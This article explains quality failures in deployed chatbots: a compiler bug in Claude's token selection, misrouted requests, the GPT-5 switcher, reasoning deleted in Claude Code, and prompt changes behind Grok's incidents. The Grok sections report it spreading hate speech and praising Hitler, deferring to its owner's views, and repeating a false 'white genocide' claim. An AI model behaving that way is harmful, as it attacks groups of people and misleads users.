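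In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was 0. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to XLA, the compiler that translates their code into instructions for the TPU. Claude's code calculated the probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, so XLA could speed up the program by converting some operations to fp32. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most likely token ran at different precisions and could disagree.

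XLA was working as designed. Its `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting permits these conversions and is on by default in the source code published by Google. In most calculations, the worst outcome is a few unnecessary digits, but a comparison between two steps needs both to use the same precision.

### The rewrite that exposed another bug

In late August 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite of its token-selection code. The new code fixed the mismatch in precision and handled tokens near the top-p threshold better. The engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause of the December problem, so they also removed the workaround.

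Anthropic's postmortem dates this release to August 25 in its summary of the bug and August 26 in its detailed account. August 26 is more likely, because the postmortem elsewhere attributes the two later bugs to releases on August 25 and 26, and the faulty server configuration was the one released on the 25th. Anthropic's status page, written during the investigation, also has this bug starting on August 26.

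The workaround had been hiding a different fault, in an operation called approximate top-k. To apply a top-p cutoff, the software has to rank the most likely tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over dozens or more, and the probabilities to be ranked are on different chips. Approximate top-k saves time by finding *most* of the highest probabilities without sorting the whole list.

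The method comes from Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, who designed it for searching large databases. It divides the list into bins, keeps only the highest entry in each bin, and sorts those. If two of the highest entries happen to be in the same bin, the method loses the lower one. With *L* bins and a search for the top *K* entries, the share that it finds is on average at least:

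((*L* − 1) / *L*)^(*K* − 1)

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the software must find the top 40. With 780 bins, the formula gives 95%, which is the default target in JAX, the Google programming library that offers this operation. The software then sorts 780 entries instead of 100,000. Samaga and colleagues later proved that about half as many bins are enough for the same target.

The tokens lost are mostly near the bottom of the top 40. The 40th token drops out if it shares a bin with any of the 39 above it, a chance of about 5%. The second token drops out only if it shares a bin with the first, a chance of 1 in 780. The most likely token can never drop out this way, because no other token in its bin can rank above it. Anthropic had used the approximation on the understanding that any errors would affect only the least likely of the tokens kept.

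The approximate operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token. Approximation alone could not have caused this, so the error had to be in how the method ran on the chip. Anthropic attributed it to a bug in XLA that had been there all along. Its engineers got correct results when they ran the same code on an ordinary processor.

Losing the top entry does far more damage than losing the 40th. If "cold" disappears from the five-token example, the software rescales the remaining probabilities, and "cool" rises to 71%, "mild" to 26% and "warm" to nearly 4%. The 99% top-p cutoff had excluded "warm", a plainly wrong word, but now includes it because "cool" and "mild" together fall short of 99%.

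Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Users' reports about Opus 3 matched the bug's symptoms. The evidence for Sonnet 4 was weaker, because the engineers could not reproduce the bug there even after a long investigation.

### Why the bug came and went

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic found that the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after approximate top-k, and on whether debugging tools were on.

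Anthropic did not explain this in detail, but compiler bugs often behave this way. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to use the chip more efficiently. XLA produces machine code for arrays of a particular size, so a batch of eight requests and a batch of 32 can run different instructions. XLA also merges neighboring operations into a single subprogram. According to Samaga and colleagues, this saves the chip from repeatedly writing results to memory and reading them back. If a programmer changes the operation before top-k, the compiler may merge the steps differently and produce different instructions for top-k itself. The error may be present in only some of these versions of the code.

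Debugging tools can have the same effect. To see an intermediate result, an engineer has to make the program save or print it, and the compiler may then be unable to merge the operations before and after that point. The bug may not occur in this new version of the program.

Users could not see the batch size either, which normally depends on how many other people are sending requests. Anthropic did not disclose which sizes triggered the bug. If those sizes were common at busy times, some users would have been right to think that Claude got worse when demand was high, though Anthropic had not lowered the model's quality on purpose.

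Batch size can change a model's answers even when nothing is broken, which makes this kind of bug harder to recognize. A chip may add long lists of numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding makes the total depend on that order, so the scores come out slightly different. In bf16, for example, 1 + 1/256 rounds to 1, and adding another 1/256 gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1/128, and bf16 can store 1 + 1/128.

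These differences are usually small, but they can soon change the text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports tests of three open models with different batch sizes. By the 20th token of the answer, 22–26% of the runs in bf16 were processing a different token, compared with none in fp32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports differences between types of GPU too, on reasoning problems whose answers ran to thousands of tokens. In bf16, the answers that differed did so after an average of 65 to 208 tokens.

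Rounding can have this effect even without a random draw. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model, TinyLlama, that always took the likeliest token. With the same prompts, only 41% of its answers were identical in bf16 and fp16, another 16-bit format, though repeated runs in bf16 always matched. When the researchers kept the bf16 weights but did the arithmetic in fp32, the answers matched the ordinary bf16 ones only 42% of the time. They concluded that the differences came from rounding rather than random behavior in the software.

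Rounding errors can change a model's answer without making it worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that rounding can change which token ranks first only if the error is larger than the gap between the top two tokens. In its tests with different batch sizes in bf16, the probability of the most likely token typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. That is enough to swap two tokens at 40.05% and 40.10%, so the user may get "that" instead of "the," but far too little to replace a token at 84% with one at 11%, which Anthropic's bug could do.

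An engineer who compares answers from two servers therefore cannot treat every difference as a fault. Comparing the probabilities is more informative, because a drop from 84% to zero is easy to distinguish from ordinary rounding. But the engineer has to make the comparison while the bug is occurring, with the right batch size and without changing the program.

Bjarke Roune, who led software development for Google's earlier TPUv3 chip, calls intermittent errors like this the worst kind of bug in AI software. A program that occasionally returns a wrong result can pass its tests and cause harm for a long time before anyone notices, while one that always crashes is unlikely to reach customers. Roune considers XLA very reliable and thinks its tests are the most comprehensive of any AI compiler's, but he concluded that approximate top-k, a fairly new operation, had not been tested enough.

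*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five programs for running language models, including the widely used vLLM and Llama.cpp, and found that more than 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash. It recommends looking for signs such as incoherent text and repeated phrases, which ChatGPT's users saw, and inconsistent outputs, which made the Claude bug hard to find.

### Why Anthropic switched to exact top-k

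Anthropic reported the compiler bug to the XLA team and worked with it on a fix. It also replaced approximate top-k in Claude with exact top-k, which finds the highest entries in the full list, so Claude no longer depended on the faulty operation at any batch size. Anthropic also moved more of the surrounding calculations to fp32 so that they would use the same precision.

Restoring the December workaround would have been a poor permanent solution. It had hidden the compiler bug by accident, and a later change to the code could have exposed the bug again.

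Engineers had avoided exact top-k because it was slow. AI chips are best at multiplying matrices, but finding the largest numbers in a list requires many comparisons on the much slower vector processor. Chern and colleagues calculated that in a typical search, a TPU v4 can do only about four simple operations per score before they slow down the matrix multiplication. Their approximate method uses three, and they concluded that a general exact method would be too slow.

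Samaga and colleagues timed top-k on a different task, picking out the largest 2% of the values inside a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model during training. On a TPUv5e, exact top-k took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that had produced the values, and the standard approximate version took nine times as long as the multiplication. These figures show why an approximation was attractive, but not how much time Anthropic had been saving when choosing Claude's next token.

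While investigating the bug, Anthropic found that exact top-k no longer slowed Claude as much as it once had. The company accepted what it called a minor loss of efficiency, without giving a figure. It warned developers that the corrected software might include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, and that in rare cases they might want to adjust their own top-p setting. Developers cannot make that adjustment with Claude Opus 4.7, a model from 2026. It ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting they send, according to OpenRouter (2026), which gives developers access to many companies' models.

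## Requests sent to the wrong server or model

The longest-lasting of the three Claude bugs of summer 2025 was in the router, which for at least a month sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. Those servers gave worse answers. OpenAI also had a routing fault that summer, when the switcher that picks a model for each ChatGPT prompt broke on the day GPT-5 launched.

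### Why providers divide their servers into pools

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip to have enough capacity, in enough parts of the world, to serve its users. Providers may also divide servers by the length of text they handle, mainly to save memory.

While a model reads a conversation, the server stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. A server set up for long texts has to reserve enough memory for a long text in every slot, so it can handle fewer requests at once. In an example from *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the same GPU memory holds 128 conversations of up to 8,000 tokens or 16 of up to 64,000. By the same arithmetic, it would hold one conversation of a million tokens.

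Few requests need so much room. In logs from Microsoft's Azure cloud, 80% of requests fit in 2,000 tokens and 92% in 8,000. Short prompts may also have to wait while the model processes a 32,000-token prompt that arrived first. A provider can reduce both problems by putting long and short requests on separate groups of servers, or pools. *FleetOpt* (2026) cites earlier work in which separate pools cut GPU costs by 16–38%.

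The router sits between the users and the pools, and its rule can be as simple as a length limit. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) simulates a router that uses a threshold of 8,192 tokens but can send requests to the other pool when their own is busy. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes other routers that adjust their rules by trial and error or learn them through reinforcement learning. It also notes that requests get longer as organizations move from chat to agents. A division of traffic that worked well last year may therefore work poorly now, which gives providers good reason to keep adjusting it.

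A routing mistake is easier for monitoring to detect when a long text goes to a short-context server, because the text does not fit and the request should fail with an error. A short text sent to a long-context server fits easily, and the server returns a normal-looking answer.

### Claude requests on the long-context servers

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's router began sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to those long-context servers. In the worst hour of August 31, the share of requests misrouted was 20 times the initial share.

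Anthropic gave different dates for each platform, as well as different shares:

| Where customers used Sonnet 4 | Share of requests misrouted | Start of the period given | Fix fully in place by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | about 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | August 5 | September 16 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | August 12 | September 18 |
| Google Vertex AI | less than 0.0004% | August 27 | September 16 |

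Anthropic did not explain why the platforms differed so much.

Anthropic reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. This figure does not distinguish users who had one from users who had hundreds. The company did not publish how many each user had, which would have shown how many people the fault seriously affected.

It is less clear when the fault ended than when it began. Anthropic corrected the routing rules on September 4 and, a few days later, reported on its status page that the problem had ended that day. According to the postmortem, however, the correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16, or all of Bedrock until September 18. Some requests may therefore have gone to the wrong servers for up to nine days after the announcement.

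Anthropic has not said why servers built for longer texts gave worse answers to short ones. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that these servers ran a version of the model with different training, in which case misrouted users were in effect talking to a different model under the same name. The inference software could also have been responsible. YaRN, a common method for extending the length of text a model can read, rescales the numbers that represent each token's position. Some programs apply the same rescaling to every text, however short, which can worsen answers to short texts.

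Another of Anthropic's routing faults was much easier to notice. On December 14, 2025, a network misconfiguration dropped requests to Claude Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models before they finished. Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration and restored service 78 minutes after the problem began.

### How sticky routing concentrates the harm

Misrouted conversations tended to stay on the long-context servers because Anthropic's routing was "sticky." Many services deliberately keep a conversation on one server to save computation. If the server that handled the last message still has the key-value cache for the conversation so far, it only has to process the new part, whereas another server would have to process the whole conversation.

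Modal, a company that rents out computing power, uses rendezvous hashing to choose a server for each request. The router applies a fixed formula to the client's identity and each server's identity, then picks the server with the highest result. A client therefore keeps getting the same server unless the set of servers changes. Modal warns programmers not to rely on this for correct results, because the router may still send a request elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing* describes another version, which keeps a conversation on the same model throughout.

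Sticky routing, which keeps a session on one server, concentrates bad answers among fewer people without changing their average share. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages in one session, 0.8% of messages go to the wrong server, and every misrouted message gets a bad answer. On average, 160 of the 20,000 answers are bad with or without sticky routing. If the router chooses a server afresh for each message, each person has a 1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰, or about 15%, chance of getting at least one bad answer. With sticky routing, only 0.8% of people are affected, but all 20 of their answers are bad.

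| Bad answers out of 20 | People, if each message is routed separately | People, if whole sessions stick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 852 | 992 |
| 1 | 137 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 11 | 8 (all 20 bad) |

With separate routing, most of the 148 people affected would ask again and get a good answer. Few would complain, and those who did would have one odd answer to show. With sticky routing, asking again in the same session does not help. The eight people affected would have good reason to say that Claude had become much worse, and the other 992 would reasonably disagree. An engineer who looked only at the average would see 0.8% in both cases.

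The difference is even larger at the worst hour's rate of 16%. If each message were misrouted independently, 97% of people would get at least one bad answer in 20, and the typical person would get about three, so nearly everyone could agree that something was wrong. If every message in a session went to the same server, 160 of 1,000 people would have a useless session and the other 840 would notice nothing.

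Claude's routing was between these extremes, since follow-up requests were likely, but not certain, to return to the same server. Each new conversation was presumably routed independently, so the fault could affect many Claude Code users even though it was concentrated in certain sessions.

A sticky fault may do extra harm in a coding assistant, because the model has to build on its earlier mistakes for the rest of the session. Starting a new conversation might have helped, but users could not tell that their server was the problem.

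### The GPT-5 switcher

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu that Altman called a "very confusing mess," according to Fortune (2025). With GPT-5, OpenAI wanted software to choose for them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needs tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this." OpenAI continues to train the router on records of when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and which answers are correct. The same question can therefore go to a different model a month later, even if neither model has changed. ChatGPT also switches users to smaller "mini" models once they reach their usage limits, so they may get weaker answers even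 when the router is working as intended.

GPT-5 launched on Thursday, August 7, 2025. The next day, Altman wrote that the switcher had broken on Thursday and was "out of commission for a chunk of the day" (statement copied in Willison, 2025). He did not give a more exact duration. *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout, bringing 4o back* reports that his version on Reddit added "we had a sev," engineers' slang for a serious incident.

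IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025), a copy of a notice from OpenAI's status page, records about six hours of errors in conversations, rather than weak answers, on launch day. It does not mention the switcher, so it does not show how long the switcher was broken.

OpenAI did not explain what the switcher did while it was broken. According to *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, it kept choosing less capable variants just after launch unless users added phrases like "think harder." If that is right, the fault harmed only people whose questions needed the reasoning model, such as those asking for help with a difficult proof. Simple questions, such as the capital of France, would have gone to the fast model anyway. People who tested GPT-5 on their hardest problems would have been the most disappointed. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the Claude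 fault was as likely to send an easy question to the wrong server as a hard one.

If adding "think harder" still worked, at least part of the router was probably still processing the prompts, and the trouble may have been partly a badly chosen threshold. Altman's statement is consistent with this, since he also said that OpenAI was changing "how the decision boundary works" so that users would get the right model more often. Suppose the router estimates how likely a question is to need reasoning and passes it to the slower model only if the estimate is above 70%. A question at 60% goes to the fast model, although it would probably have benefited from more reasoning. Lowering the threshold to 50% sends that question to the slower model, but it also makes more people wait and uses more computing. Users may see the same symptoms from a badly chosen threshold as from a broken switcher, but restarting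 the switcher would not fix the threshold.

The faulty switcher cannot account for every complaint. Some users told Altman on Reddit that GPT-5 worked less well for them than GPT-4o, and one critic told Fortune that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 "was not noticeably better." They may have been judging GPT-5 at its best. OpenAI published no figures for how many prompts went to the wrong model on launch day, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the disappointment came from the fault. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking by hand, and OpenAI later withdrew the switcher for most users.

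### When a provider switches models on purpose

Providers may also deliberately send users' requests to a different model. On February 12, 2026, a user of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, noticed that it had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that the answers were coming from `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, according to *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News.

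The likely reason was a safety measure. OpenAI was rerouting some Codex users after automated checks flagged suspicious cybersecurity activity, according to company guidance quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. Users could regain access by verifying their identity. One person in the thread complained that the checks were also flagging innocent work. OpenAI said it planned to add notices for rerouted users. Without them, users could easily mistake the switch for a decline in the model they had chosen.

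OpenAI described a different arrangement for API requests. If the checks found enough suspicious activity, the company could withdraw access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and requests would return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. An error is more disruptive than an answer from an older model, but the developer learns of the change immediately instead of having to guess from the speed or quality of the replies.

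The Codex user could tell from a log which model had answered because the two models had different names. A log of model names would probably not have helped a Claude user in August 2025, since Anthropic counted the misrouted requests as Sonnet 4 requests. The right model in the right pool can still perform differently on different machines. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported slightly weaker results on some of the older hardware that OpenAI used for Codex.

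## Changes to the instructions and software around the model

A model with the right weights on the right server can still give worse answers if the harness gives it a lower effort setting, less of the conversation or worse instructions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made a damaging change of each kind in Claude Code. It lowered the default reasoning effort, deleted more of Claude's earlier reasoning than it meant to, and told Claude to write less.

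Altered instructions led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025 and to praise Hitler that July.

### How hard Claude thinks

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, one token at a time like any other text. Longer reasoning generally gives better answers, according to Anthropic, but it also makes the user wait longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance.

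Developers who used earlier Opus models had to set a fixed budget for reasoning tokens. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide for each prompt whether to reason and how much. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* explains that an effort setting with four levels (low, medium, high and max) adjusts how readily the model reasons. Claude Code sends the chosen level with its requests, so Anthropic can make the model think less for everyone on the default by changing one value.

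Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at high effort. Some users complained that it occasionally thought so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort avoided these waits and was much faster on most tasks in the company's tests, with only slightly weaker results, so Anthropic made it the default on March 4.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, dates the change to March 3. He wrote that his team tries not to change settings on users' behalf, so it announced this change in a dialog that let them opt out. Claude Code also displayed the effort level the first few times users opened it. The release note, preserved in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, described the new default for Max and Team subscribers and how to change it.

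Some users still missed the change. One told Cherny that he had learned of it only when output quality "nosedived," and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic added more reminders, but most users stayed on medium. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers could not change the default in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work.

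The lower default cannot explain every bad answer that spring. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote on X that he had set effort to max and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy." Cherny read five transcripts from another dissatisfied user and found that every request had used high effort. He wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made something up, such as a version number for the payment company Stripe's API, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

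Adaptive thinking had apparently allotted no thinking to these questions. Five transcripts from someone who was already complaining cannot show how common this was, and Anthropic's postmortem does not mention it. But it would explain why raising the effort setting did not help everyone. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off, which restores a fixed thinking budget.

### Why returning to an old conversation is expensive

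Anthropic made its second change to save money on conversations that users had left for a while. The harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so processing it from scratch each time would be very wasteful. In a conversation of 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, the server would process 1,000 tokens for the first request, 2,000 for the second and 100,000 for the last, or about five million in total.

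Prompt caching avoids most of this work by reusing the key-value cache from the previous request if the new request begins with the same text. In the example, caching reduces the total from five million tokens to 100,000. Cherny wrote that in a normal Claude Code conversation of *N* messages, *N* − 1 are already in the cache.

To free memory, the server discards the cache after a period of inactivity. Cherny wrote in the discussion of *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) that this period is one hour for Claude Code's main agent. If a user returns after that, the server has to process every message again. In an extreme case, such as a conversation of 900,000 tokens, the first message after the break would use up a significant part of the user's allowance, especially on the cheaper Pro plan.

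The Claude Code team first tried to change users' habits by posting advice on social media and adding a tip in the program that recommended clearing old conversations. It then tried removing parts of the conversation after a break, including old messages, tool results and reasoning. According to Cherny, removing the reasoning worked best.

Deleting old reasoning once the cache has expired makes some sense, because the server has to process the conversation again anyway. Removing text then loses no stored results and leaves less to process. The harness was meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then resume sending all the reasoning. Anthropic released the change on March 26 with a bug that made the harness delete the old reasoning on every turn.

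### One session, turn by turn

Suppose a programmer spends the morning with Claude Code on a shop's website. They exchange three messages, and Claude writes one block of reasoning for each, though real turns often have several. The programmer then goes to lunch for 70 minutes.

When the fourth message arrives, the harness detects that the session has been idle for over an hour. It sets a flag that makes the API keep only the latest block of reasoning, so Claude can read block 3 but not blocks 1 and 2, as Anthropic intended. The programmer has asked Claude to fix a crash in the code that reads dates. In block 4, Claude works out that the billing program depends on the old date format, so it leaves the date function alone and adds a workaround elsewhere.

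The harness should now clear the flag, but it keeps sending it.

| Turn | Earlier reasoning Claude should have had | Earlier reasoning Claude had |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (first after the break) | block 3 | block 3 |
| 5 | blocks 3–4 | block 4 |
| 6 | blocks 3–5 | block 5 |
| 7 | blocks 3–6 | block 6 |

By turn 6, the conversation still shows the strange workaround Claude added, but not the reason for it. If the programmer asks Claude to tidy up the code, it may well remove the workaround and break the billing program. It may also investigate the date function again. The user's messages, Claude's replies and its edits remain in the conversation, which helps explain why Claude could keep working while seeming forgetful and repetitive.

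The bug was worse if the user sent a follow-up while Claude was using a tool. The harness treated the follow-up as a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning for the job it was doing. This continued for as long as the program ran.

Users had little chance of seeing what had gone wrong, because scrolling back through the conversation would have shown nothing missing. Anthropic's *Context editing*, a guide for developers, explains that the API removes reasoning on the server, just before the text reaches the model, while the user's own program keeps the full conversation. By default, according to the guide, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 keep only the last turn's reasoning, while newer models, including the two that this bug affected, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, keep all of it. The bug therefore left the newer models with roughly as much of their earlier reasoning as the older ones normally get. The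 newer models may have managed less well with so little, since Anthropic had presumably tuned them to work with the rest.

The repeated deletion also interfered with the cache, which the server can use only up to the point where the new request differs from the stored text. On turn 6 of the example, the stored conversation includes block 4, but the new request omits it. According to Anthropic's guide, deleting reasoning invalidates the cache from the point of the deletion, so the server has to process everything after block 4 again, including any files Claude has opened since. Without the bug, it would have to process only the newest message.

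Anthropic believes this is why some users were reaching their usage limits faster than they expected. It published no figures, and the bug was probably not the only cause. Claude Code's changelog for April 14 lists a fix for another fault, which had shortened the life of the cache from an hour to five minutes for subscribers who had turned off usage reporting. Resuming a conversation after more than five minutes could therefore use as much of their limit as resuming it after more than an hour. Even when the cache worked as designed, returning to a very long conversation after an hour used a lot of a user's limit. On April 12, two days after Anthropic fixed the deletion bug, Cherny still listed this among the main reasons for the complaints.

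Anthropic called an idle session a "corner case," but for some heavy users idle sessions were common. Willison counted 11 Claude Code sessions that he had left open for later, after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. The Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB often left sessions for hours or days, expecting to find the "full context and power" on returning. Even the intended single deletion was unwelcome to people like this. Another user wanted Claude Code to show how much of the allowance a full conversation would use and let the user decide whether to drop the old reasoning. Since April 4, the program had shown Pro subscribers something similar to the first part of this request, an estimate of how many tokens the next message would send uncached.

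### A limit of 25 words

Claude Opus 4.7 came out on April 16. It writes more than Opus 4.6, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten its answers through training, changes to how Claude Code displays reasoning, and the system prompt. One instruction it added to the prompt was to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail.

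This line made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company wrote that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Most users would not notice a 3% drop in a single answer, but the extra mistakes can add up over a long coding session.

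Anthropic did not explain why shorter text would lead to worse code. A likely reason is that what Claude writes between tool calls becomes part of what it reads next. Between opening one file and editing another, it might note that two functions share a setting and that changing one will break the other. A 25-word limit leaves little room for such notes. Claude can still put them in its reasoning, but under adaptive thinking it sometimes does not reason at all.

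The 25-word and 100-word limits also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic had written them while preparing Claude Code for the wordier Opus 4.7. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. The user quoted other phrases, such as "short and concise," so Anthropic may have removed the limits, as it said it had, and left other requests for brevity in place.

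### Whether Anthropic degraded Claude on purpose

Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The deletion bug and the length limit are both consistent with this. Nobody meant the harness to delete reasoning on every turn. Anthropic did intend to shorten Claude's answers, but after weeks of testing it believed the shorter ones would be just as good.

The lower reasoning effort is harder to reconcile with the statement because Anthropic knew it would make answers slightly worse. The model itself had not changed, and Anthropic had told Claude Code users about the new default, which most of them could reverse with one command. But most people kept the default and got weaker answers than they had in February. The statement is therefore misleading about the product subscribers pay for, even though it is true of the model.

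Critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the setting to save its own computing power. Nolan reported that rivals were among the accusers, and noted that Anthropic had recently had outages, tightened limits at peak hours, and announced fewer large data-center deals than some competitors. In an internal memo, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough capacity a "strategic misstep." A competitor's opinion is weak evidence, but according to InfoQ, Anthropic itself told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry. A company spokesperson again denied, as Anthropic had in 2025, that it degrades its models to serve demand.

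*The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) makes the most detailed case for a financial motive. It cites Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who calculated that her Claude Code usage in March would have cost $42,121 at pay-per-use rates, about 105 times the $400 she paid for her subscription. Those rates presumably include a profit, so Anthropic's own costs would have been lower, and few subscribers use Claude Code as heavily as she did. Still, a provider that charges a flat fee has an obvious reason to want its models to think less for its heaviest users.

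The article wrongly claims that Anthropic made the change without mentioning it in any release notes, as the note of March 4 shows. It also predicted that full-strength reasoning would become a feature of more expensive plans, and at first this seemed to be happening. On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who used an API key or another company's cloud, according to the changelog. Pro and Max subscribers got it back about two weeks later, as Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) records, although the postmortem gives only the earlier date. But they paid nothing extra for it, and when Opus 4.8 became the default model for Max subscribers in May, it also defaulted to high effort, according to Anthropic (2026).

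The motives are hard to separate because the same tokens make the user wait, use up the user's allowance and occupy Anthropic's chips. Cherny described medium effort as the best point on a curve of intelligence against "latency/cost," without specifying whose cost. A commenter quoted by InfoQ had the same suspicion about the deletion of old reasoning and called latency "a convenient excuse." Anthropic could have wanted both shorter waits and lower costs, and the published evidence does not show how much weight it gave to each.

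Unlike the change of March 4, the length limit came without a notice, which drew another complaint. The changelog for April 16 lists a new effort level for Opus 4.7 and a new color theme, but not the instruction to write less. A commenter in InfoQ's article argued that a company that has published benchmark results using one system prompt should at least tell users when it switches to another.

### Grok's old instructions

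xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to posts that mention its account on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that runs before a post reaches the model. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the account offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

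xAI's explanation was that the update had unintentionally restored a set of instructions that the company no longer used. It tested variations of these instructions to see which ones caused the trouble and identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the remaining one to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI wrote, Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values and reinforced any hate speech already in a thread.

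Some evidence supports this. xAI said that none of its other services that used Grok models were affected, which would be expected if the fault was in software that only the X account used. But this evidence also comes from the company, which did not publish its test results or the code that had changed.

Other evidence suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified," according to *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025). He pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before Grok did, and several users then argued with it in vain. CBS News reported that when users told Grok it had misidentified a person in one of its attacks, it admitted the mistake but went on making antisemitic comments about the same name, sometimes later in the same conversation. If Grok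 had merely been matching the tone of a thread, it should have softened when users objected.

These examples contradict the claim that Grok was echoing other people, which Musk also made when he called it "too compliant to user prompts." The old instructions may still have contributed, since the line about offending people applied in every thread, whatever its tone. But none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from somewhere else, such as the posts Grok read or its training. CBS News reported that some users thought it was drawing on far-right troll accounts. xAI stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true, but a model's response to a provocative instruction also depends on its weights, and another model might have been rude without praising Hitler.

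Without the code, outsiders also cannot tell how far the return of the instructions was an accident. Musk had recently indicated that he wanted Grok to be less "politically correct," and on July 4 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. One of the restored lines closely fits that aim. This may be a coincidence, since xAI could have written the line earlier for the same purpose and then dropped it.

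The newly launched Grok 4 had a different fault at about the same time. When a user asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI attributed this to the model's own inference that it should agree with the company or its owner, and changed the system prompt to stop this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

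### The unauthorized edit of May 2025

Two months before the Hitler posts, Grok had begun answering unrelated questions with false claims about violence against white South Africans. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's X account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, Gizmodo reported. The edit was an instruction for Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its code review, but did not name the person or publish the edit.

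The failure fits a changed prompt. Grok brought up the same subject whatever people asked, and it seemed normal again by the next day. A fix that fast is much easier to make by deleting a line from the prompt than by retraining the model. Grok also wrote to users that it had instructions to accept the "white genocide" story as real and to bring it up in answers to unrelated questions. This is weaker evidence, because models' explanations of their own behavior are often made up. Nothing published confirms that the employee acted alone or explains why the employee made the change.

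xAI had given a similar explanation in February 2025, when Grok's prompt contained a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the company's chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said that Musk had not been involved, according to Fortune (2025). The company removed the line once users had pointed it out.

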